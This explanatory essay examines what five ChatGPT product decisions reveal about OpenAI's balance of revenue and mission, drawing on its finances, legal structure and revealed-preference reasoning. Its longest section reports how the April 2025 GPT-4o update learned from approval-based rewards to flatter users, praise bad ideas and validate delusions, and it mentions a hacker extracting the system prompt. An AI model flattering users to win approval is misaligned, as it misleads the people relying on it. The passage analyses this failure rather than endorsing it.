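# What ChatGPT's product choices show about OpenAI's commercial and mission priorities

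## OpenAI's mission, its finances and ChatGPT

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It is best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022 that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The company says it has a charitable purpose, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. It funds its work with investors' money and revenue from its products, mainly ChatGPT.

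OpenAI's commercial and mission aims often align, since a more useful chatbot helps its users and also sells more subscriptions. They conflict when a change would raise revenue or usage but leave users worse off, or when caution would slow growth. OpenAI has faced several such choices since April 2025.

### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. It describes its mission there as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

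OpenAI also wrote in the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," meaning that its main obligation is to act in humanity's interest. The company expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

The Charter puts humanity ahead of employees and investors, but it does not rule out profit or imply any rule about advertising. Most of it concerns AGI rather than consumer chatbots, although its commitment on harmful uses covers AI in general.

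Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings that its stated goal in 2016 and 2017 was to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to help the world build safe AI. The present one-sentence mission omits both the phrase about financial return and the mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told the magazine that without an explicit mention of safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new guiding principles, which a comparison on the news site index.vn found vaguer than the Charter, with fewer commitments by OpenAI itself and more suggestions for governments and the industry.

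A separate document, the Model Spec, sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, including in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and has revised it since. It is far more specific than the mission. For instance, it includes an instruction to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

### Legal form and the duties that come with it

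OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped at a maximum of 100 times their investment. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the present arrangement to 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents). The restructuring removed the caps, and all investors now hold ordinary stock. When it closed, the Foundation had 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had 47%. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace them.

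Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit. They do not have to put the company's mission first. The same section protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the 2026 ruling in which the court applied that protection. The case concerned the sale of a company, so it does not directly address product decisions, but it suggests that directors have wide latitude.

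The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Group's board may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it deals with safety and security issues. Delaware News (2025) lists the same condition among those that Delaware secured. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.

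Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, compared the old and new arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and concluded that the mission now outranks profit for safety and security decisions but "otherwise no". The campaign also complained that the committee's powers were either loosely defined or set out in documents that OpenAI has not published. Releasing a new model clearly counts as a safety and security issue, but advertising or a target for daily users does so much less obviously, and directors would probably treat either as a matter for ordinary balancing.

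The campaign also had doubts about the directors. All but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the Group's board, so largely the same people must protect the mission in one role and weigh it against profit in the other. Shareholders, too, can remove Group directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In a later update, Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the restructuring a major loss for the public, but credited the nonprofit with keeping its responsibility for safety.

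OpenAI announced four of the five product decisions at issue between April and mid-October 2025, before this structure existed. The fifth, advertising, came afterwards. The first four fell under the 2019 arrangement, which by the campaign's account ranked profit below the mission in every kind of decision. On paper, then, they were subject to a stricter standard than advertising was.

### Users and subscriptions

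OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists four ChatGPT tiers for individuals, named Free, Go, Plus and Pro. At the start of 2026, the American prices were $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, and each tier offered more use and stronger models than the one below it. Organisations buy seats on separate business plans. OpenAI also earns money from advertising on the cheaper tiers and from developers who pay to build on its models, so ChatGPT subscriptions are only part of its revenue.

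On 2 December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers and had about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that about 8% of users pay.

The number of paying users has grown quickly, though by less than the reported totals suggest. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, but that number covered only individuals, whereas the December total includes business plans. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Including them raises the February total to about 59 million and lowers the growth since then from 100% to around 70%. This estimate is approximate because OpenAI has not explained how the December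 total divides between individuals and businesses or whether it includes education accounts.

About eleven in twelve users pay no subscription, and every question they ask uses computing time that OpenAI pays for. Free access on this scale is also the company's most visible way of spreading the benefits of AI. Any decision about how to earn money from these users therefore affects both its commercial aims and its mission.

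### Revenue, losses and computing costs

The firmest figures are for 2025. They come from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified in June 2026, and OpenAI declined to comment on them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported revenue of $13 billion against spending of $34 billion. A fuller breakdown appears in 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews:

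| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Total costs and expenses | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Net loss | $5.09 billion | $38.5 billion |

OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better measure of how the business did in 2025 than its net loss, which includes a $41.55 billion non-cash accounting charge. The charge arose when the conversion to a for-profit company changed the book value of investors' rights. Other gains of about $24 billion must have offset part of it, or the net loss would be larger. Revenue more than tripled in a year and spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $3.40 to $2.60, but the operating loss still more than doubled.

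Computing accounts for much of the spending. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, compared with $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. It paid Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power, $17.2 billion in the year, which is half its costs and more than its revenue. That sum only roughly indicates what OpenAI spent on computing, because it includes some sales and administrative charges and excludes any payments to other suppliers.

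No comparable accounts exist yet for 2026. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that losses were widening and that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had overtaken OpenAI on revenue. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to put about $600 billion into AI infrastructure by 2030, some 46 times its 2025 revenue, but it does not yet have most of that money. The company had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and raised another $122 billion early in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion.

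### The public share offering

An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange, is one way to raise such sums. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for one with the American securities regulator (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026). The expected listing date has since changed. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In September Altman ruled out 2026. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

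Altman cited safety as the reason OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that the company's structure exists so that it can make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The timing makes this a less clear case of the mission prevailing, because the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay. A leading consideration then was the stock market debut of SpaceX, whose shares jumped and quickly tumbled.

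Private investors have been cautious as well. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion when interest fell short. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported an $11 billion instalment in early November. Pritchard (2026), citing the Financial Times in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, reported that the company then extended the round, which was still open at the start of December. The difficulty of raising money gives OpenAI a reason to show investors that revenue and use are rising.

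### The people and the decisions

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and sits on the Foundation's board. Nick Turley was head of ChatGPT throughout 2025. Fidji Simo, previously chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined in August 2025 as chief executive of applications, in charge of OpenAI's consumer and business products. She arrived after the April 2025 model update, so she had no part in it. Adam Fry was head of consumer products by November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

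The five decisions, in order of announcement, are these:

| Announced | What OpenAI decided | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | To release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that proved sycophantic | Withdrawn; the rollback began on 28 April 2025 |
| August 2025 | To treat users' return to ChatGPT as a sign of success | No announced withdrawal |
| 30 September 2025 | To launch Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video | Closed in 2026 |
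| 14 October 2025 | To allow sexual content for verified adults | Shelved before launch |
| 16 January 2026 | To test advertising on the Free and Go tiers in the United States | Advertising in operation |

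## How a product choice can be evidence of priorities

Outsiders can see what OpenAI launched, changed or withdrew, but they usually have to infer why. Economists have long argued over when a motive can be inferred from a decision.

OpenAI could be described as mission-first or commercial-first. Both kinds of organisation may care about money and about their mission, but when revenue or growth conflicts with the stated mission, a mission-first organisation gives up revenue or growth, while a commercial-first organisation puts them ahead of the mission. OpenAI's revealed priority is the ranking of aims that an observer would infer from the company's actions rather than its statements.

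### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists could avoid making claims about mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version, in which X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who picks X when Y is also available. The method also requires some consistency, so someone who picks X over Y today must not pick Y over X tomorrow when both are available. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in dropping mental states altogether, but they still infer preferences from choices.

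Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that the meaning of a choice can depend on the other options. In one example, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. The guest likes apples either way. Similarly, if OpenAI's only alternative to advertising was to cut what free users get, choosing advertising may show concern for access. If it could also have spent less on data centres, the same choice may show that it valued expansion more than an ad-free product.

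Choices also depend on beliefs, an argument the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. People choose a university course, for instance, partly because of what they think it will lead to, so the choice alone does not show what they want. Lehtinen (2013), commenting on Hausman's work, concludes that choices are reliable evidence of preferences if the chooser's beliefs and constraints are reasonably well known.

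How much a product choice shows about OpenAI's priorities depends on what its leaders expected to happen, which is often unknown. Michigan Public (2025) quoted an unnamed former OpenAI engineer who defended the release of the Sora video app partly by arguing that someone else would have released one anyway. If OpenAI's leaders agreed, they would have expected much of the harm to happen regardless, so the launch would show little about how much they minded it. But the engineer was not speaking for them, and also gave a commercial reason, that OpenAI should try to dominate the market. Anyone who already wants to launch a product also has a motive to believe that someone else would release it anyway.

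In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* (October 2025), the writer Cal Newport argued that a company expecting its technology to transform the economy soon would not bother with a video feed or erotica. Newport concluded from the same launch that OpenAI had lost confidence in how powerful its AI would be. This explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's infrastructure plans, which make little sense unless the company expects very large returns from AI. Still, it shows how a change in a company's beliefs can look like a change in its priorities, even if its values have stayed the same.

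People may also choose strategically because they know others are watching. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* attributes to Sen the argument that it is an open, empirical question whether behaviour expresses a person's real preferences or serves some covert end. OpenAI has investors, regulators and critics to consider, so it might hold back a product to reassure an attorney general, or launch one to impress investors before a funding round.

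### Companies as coalitions

A company's priorities are harder to infer than a person's because its decisions result from bargaining among people who want different things. Richard Cyert and James March developed this view in a 1963 book on how firms make decisions. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) quotes their claim that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". March described the executive as a political broker who cannot end the conflict simply by paying people and getting them to agree on one overriding goal.

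Cyert and March thought that coalitions often hold together through commitments about policy. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour certain subjects. If a team at an AI company wanted advertising, it could likewise win over doubtful colleagues by promising to keep advertisers from influencing the chatbot's answers. That promise might bind the company in practice even if nobody at the top ranked users' trust above revenue.

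They also expected teams to slant the information they pass on, and recipients to allow for this. Suppose an AI company launches a product after some of its testers objected. Its leaders may have understood the risk and accepted it. They may also have heard only a mild version of the objection, or discounted it because they were used to exaggerated warnings. An outsider who sees only the launch cannot tell which happened.

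Bargaining can even make a company's choices inconsistent when each person in it has consistent preferences. If three teams vote on advertising, tighter limits for free users and slower spending, one majority can prefer advertising to tighter limits, another tighter limits to slower spending, and a third slower spending to advertising. The result then depends on the order of the votes, so it doesn't reveal a stable ranking.

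It can still make sense to speak of a company's priorities. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat preferences as real to the extent that they help explain and predict behaviour. Calling OpenAI commercial-first in this sense is a prediction that it will usually choose revenue or growth when either conflicts with the mission, not a judgement about whether Altman is sincere.

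### The likelihood ratio

To test that prediction, an observer can estimate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a product choice if OpenAI is commercial-first divided by its probability if OpenAI is mission-first. A ratio above 1 favours the commercial-first description, a ratio below 1 favours the mission-first one, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the general rule for updating, using the name "Bayes factor" for the quantity that plays this role:

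odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is commercial-first rather than mission-first. The observer thinks a commercial-first company would launch advertising with probability 0.9 and a mission-first company with probability 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. The observer also thinks a commercial-first company would overrule objecting testers with probability 0.6 and a mission-first company with probability 0.2, a ratio of 3. If the two choices are independent for each type of company, the ratios multiply to 4.5. After seeing both choices, the observer would put the odds that the company is commercial-first at 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%.

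| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability if commercial-first | Probability if mission-first | Likelihood ratio | Chance of commercial-first, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches advertising | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Overrules testers | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
| Both, if independent | 0.54 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Both, with a possible cash shortage behind them | 0.54 | 0.18 | 3 | 75% |
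| Both, when the observer knows of the shortage | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 60% |

The last two rows show what happens when the choices share a cause. Suppose that either kind of company has an even chance of running short of cash, and that a shortage doesn't change how a commercial-first company behaves. A mission-first company launches advertising with probability 0.9 if it is short of cash and 0.3 if it is not. It overrules its testers with probability 0.4 if it is short of cash and never does so otherwise. These probabilities still average 0.6 and 0.2, but the two choices now tend to occur together, so the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.18, instead of 0.12. The combined ratio falls to 3, the same as for overruling the testers alone. The advertising adds no evidence in this example because a mission-first company that overrules its testers must be short of cash, which makes it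 as likely as a commercial-first company to launch advertising.

An observer who already knows about the shortage should be even more cautious. With a shortage, the mission-first company makes both choices with probability 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, so the ratio is only 1.5. This is closer to OpenAI's situation, because its losses and need for capital are public knowledge.

OpenAI's need for cash comes partly from its own choices about how much to build. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledges that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. If the spending is really a bet on commercial dominance, the cash shortage results from the company's priorities, and treating it as outside pressure would excuse the company too much.

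These results are sensitive to both the assumed probabilities and the starting odds. If a mission-first company would launch advertising with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, the ratio for advertising drops from 1.5 to about 1.1. A combined ratio of 4.5 moves someone who begins with odds of 4 to 1 against the commercial-first description to a probability of about 53% that it is correct, and someone who begins at 4 to 1 in favour to about 95%. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, ratios between 1 and 3 are barely worth mentioning and only those above 20 are strong evidence, a level that a single product decision will rarely reach.

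### Looking at many choices

One remedy is to look at more decisions. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, did this by comparing for-profit, nonprofit and government-owned hospitals in the United States, using data on more than 30 medical services at urban general hospitals between 1988 and 2000. Horwitz thought differences in one or two services would not be enough to infer motives, and so grouped the services by profitability to see whether each type of hospital consistently favored services that were more or less profitable.

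For-profit hospitals sought profit the most, and government hospitals were the most willing to provide needed but unprofitable services. Nonprofits were often in between. Horwitz considered whether the hospitals differed only because some could raise capital more cheaply, but concluded that differences in their objectives explained the results better. Horwitz also accounted for the fact that a hospital's decisions in one year are related to its decisions in the next.

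There is much less evidence about OpenAI. Only a handful of its decisions are well documented, and there is no large group of similar companies under different kinds of ownership to compare it with.

The hospital research also suggests that organisations with different aims can behave quite similarly. In a later study by Horwitz and Austin Nichols, reported by Healthcare Dive, for-profit hospitals were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for nonprofits and 22.2% for government hospitals. Competition may narrow the gap further. Horwitz and Nichols (2011) note in *Rural Hospital Ownership* that nonprofits with more for-profit competitors nearby offer services more like those of for-profits. It is unclear whether the nonprofits are replacing revenue lost to those competitors or whether the local market favours such services anyway. An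 AI company with strong rivals could similarly come to behave like them without any change in its leaders' aims.

### When revenue funds the mission

The central difficulty is that a mission-first company also needs money. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo wrote that the company's pursuit of advertising "is always in support of that mission". In February 2026, OpenAI said that advertising helps pay for the infrastructure behind the Free and Go tiers and for improvements to its models. This argument is reasonable, since a company that runs out of money cannot pursue its mission.

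If the argument that revenue serves the mission is right, mission-first and commercial-first companies will often make the same choice, and the likelihood ratio for that choice will be close to 1. But the argument can justify almost anything profitable. If every extra dollar serves the mission, revenue and mission never conflict, and no product decision could count as evidence that OpenAI puts revenue first. A case is therefore informative only if earning the money would harm the people the mission is supposed to benefit.

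Researchers have met the same problem in microfinance, the business of making small loans to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. Many of these lenders say their mission is to reduce poverty, and critics suspect "mission drift" when the average loan gets larger, because larger loans usually go to richer customers. In *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) point out that larger loans can have innocent explanations. Existing customers may have earned the right to borrow more, or the lender may be using profits from richer customers to subsidise a larger number of poor ones. They describe a "thin line" between this subsidy and mission drift, and argue that researchers could not tell the two apart in existing empirical studies.

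BRAC is a Bangladeshi organisation devoted to reducing poverty, while Spandana was an Indian lender that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services. In 2007 BRAC's average loan was $188 and Spandana's was $199. It would be hard to guess their different missions from an $11 gap. In a later review of the literature, Serrano-Cinca and colleagues describe the debate over whether lenders abandoned their missions as still open. There is evidence that some did, but it is doubtful that the industry as a whole did.

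Armendáriz and Szafarz suggest testing whether a lender crowds out the poor as it grows. For ChatGPT, the equivalent test is whether advertising gives free users more than they would otherwise have had, such as higher limits or better models, or whether OpenAI begins to design the free product around advertisers at those users' expense. Armendáriz and Szafarz warn that their test needs a well-defined notion of poverty, and "benefits all of humanity" is considerably harder to define.

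### Five more telling signs

When measures of a product conflict, OpenAI's choice between them helps distinguish the two descriptions better than the bare fact of a launch. Product teams usually have several measures, such as how many people return, how users rate answers and what expert testers think. When they all agree, a launch is weak evidence of priorities. When usage goes up but testers think the product has become worse for people, the company has to decide which matters more. OpenAI has stated its priority for advertising: "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." A choice is most informative when there is evidence that the people making it knew about the conflict, because otherwise it may reflect poor communication.

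Giving up profit is evidence that a company puts its mission first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a commercial-first company would give up a profitable feature with probability 0.1 and a mission-first company with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.25, which would lower the earlier odds of 4.5 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. The sacrifice has to be real, though, and a company gives up little when it closes a product that is losing money or drops a feature that a regulator was about to ban. A delay also costs less than a cancellation, unless a competitor takes the customers in the meantime.

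Promises are easy to make, so it matters more whether a company keeps them under pressure. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads. Keeping these promises while advertising is still small would be weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than keeping them after advertising had become a large source of income and breaking them would be profitable. Some of the promises are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether an ad-free plan exists, but only people with access to OpenAI's internal targets can see whether its teams are optimising for time spent.

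The reasons a company gives for reversing a product choice can also be informative. Altman promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. A specific reason is more useful than a general one because outsiders can check it against the timing and later decisions. A company that says it withdrew a feature because it harmed users, for example, should be reluctant to cause the same harm with another product. If the company withdraws the feature only after a public outcry, the reversal is weak evidence of its priorities, because a company that put commercial goals first would also want to protect its reputation.

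Finally, whether a company looked for harms before launch is evidence of its priorities. Altman committed OpenAI to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence comes in. Naming a risk is not enough to meet that standard. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* that the company voiced those concerns as it introduced Sora. This shows that OpenAI had thought about the harms and cannot plead ignorance, but not that anyone had measured them or that a bad result could have stopped the launch. A commercial-first company would also test for harms that might lead to lawsuits or drive customers away, so the most revealing tests are for harms that would be good for business, such as compulsive use.

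### Hindsight and selective reporting

These decisions should be judged by what OpenAI knew, or could easily have found out, when it made them, rather than by how they turned out. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. The caution may still have been sensible given what the company knew then. Similarly, a launch that went badly doesn't prove that the company was careless, since even careful companies sometimes release something harmful, and careless companies sometimes avoid harm by luck.

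The decisions that become public are also unlikely to be representative, because journalists are more likely to report a scandal than a feature that a team quietly abandoned. Suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between revenue and mission and chooses the mission in 80. If journalists report 15 of the 20 cases where it chose revenue and only 5 of the 80 where it chose the mission, the company will appear to choose revenue 75% of the time, although the true rate is 20%.

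The bias can also favour the company. In Horwitz's hospital data, almost 18% of for-profit hospitals in 1988 did not report whether they offered emergency services, compared with about 3% of nonprofits. Horwitz could fill some of the gaps from the same hospital's answers in other years, but outsiders have no similar way to fill the gaps in OpenAI's record. The company chooses which tests and internal debates to publish, and it has an obvious reason to publicise its restraint and keep quiet about warnings it ignored. The five decisions since April 2025 all attracted attention, so they can show that OpenAI put revenue ahead of other goals in some cases or behind them in others, but not how often it did either.

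## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become sycophantic. The company published two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May. In November the New York Times published an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on most of what happened but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned about the problem.

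OpenAI had wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two explanations, OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### How OpenAI trained the update

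A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI then trains it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

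OpenAI rates answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them, and gives each of these reward signals its own weight. A model can learn to flatter people without being instructed to if flattering responses score even slightly higher on the weighted total than candid ones.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the clicks in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The person who rates an answer is also the person who asked the question, and the AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the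 model* (Lambert, 2025), thinks this probably leads to sycophancy.

A toy example shows how such a signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

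candid reply = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when *w*, the weight on approval, is more than a third, because 0.6 + 0.3*w* is then greater than 0.8 − 0.3*w*.

| Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
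| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose each moves 20% of the weight from the primary signal to approval. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher, but with both, the flattering reply does. OpenAI similarly tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. Its early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish the real weights or explain what the primary signal measures, so outsiders cannot check this diagnosis.

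Nathan Lambert, who writes about how AI companies train language models, suspects that a further problem was a second model, used to predict users' clicks, that was too easy to exploit. OpenAI probably trained such a model because users cannot rate every response written during training. Any such predictor makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to find the responses it overrates.

### Testing and the decision to launch

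OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with a small number of users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

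HH also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. These cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking help to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress.

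The A/B test could not make up for the missing evaluation. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, and it used those clicks as one of the measures in the test. If the training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the company intends. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, according to one of its members. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and over-the-top in how it validated users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

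OpenAI rolled out HH anyway over 24 and 25 April. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". A week later the company wrote that it had had to choose whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its expert testers' subjective concerns. It had launched because of the positive signals from users, and it wrote that this "was the wrong call".

| Question | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
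|---|---|---|
| What did the A/B test show? | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily (four unnamed employees) |
| What did expert testers report? | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style | The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off (one unnamed member) and discussed its sycophancy on Slack (three unnamed employees) |
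| Why did OpenAI launch? | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics prevailed over the vibe check (no source given) |
| Which version did it restore? | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The two accounts of the warning are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The employees say colleagues had identified the problem by name. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, or never reached whoever approved the launch. That would fit Cyert and March's picture of a company in which warnings weaken as they pass between teams. The newspaper does not report who made the final decision or what that person had read, but it says Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the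 update.

OpenAI confirmed that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns" as well as clicks and side-by-side preferences, but it did not disclose whether users' daily returns influenced this launch. The claim that they did relies on the four unnamed employees. Four is a reasonable number of sources for such a claim, and Turley confirmed on the record that OpenAI had measured how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023.

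### The withdrawal and the return to GG

Users began complaining almost at once. In the most widely mocked example, which Willison (2025) reproduced, someone proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius, and the user reported that it had recommended investing $30,000. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and whom ChatGPT praised for clear thinking. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned publicly that training models to please people was dangerous.

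By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions of the prompt. According to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), the earlier version told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI did not confirm the wording. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

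OpenAI had released the older version, GG, in late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding. They give no source for this explanation, but Altman's post is good evidence that the company knew GG had a similar fault. GPT-5, which the newspaper describes as less validating, did not become the default until August.

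Keeping GG may still have been defensible. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many of them wanted help with code or homework and would have been worse off with an older model. OpenAI was also working on new fixes. But OpenAI emphasised in its explanations that the restored version was more balanced than HH, and did not warn users that it was also too sycophantic. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice could reasonably have concluded that the problem was over.

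### What OpenAI promised to change

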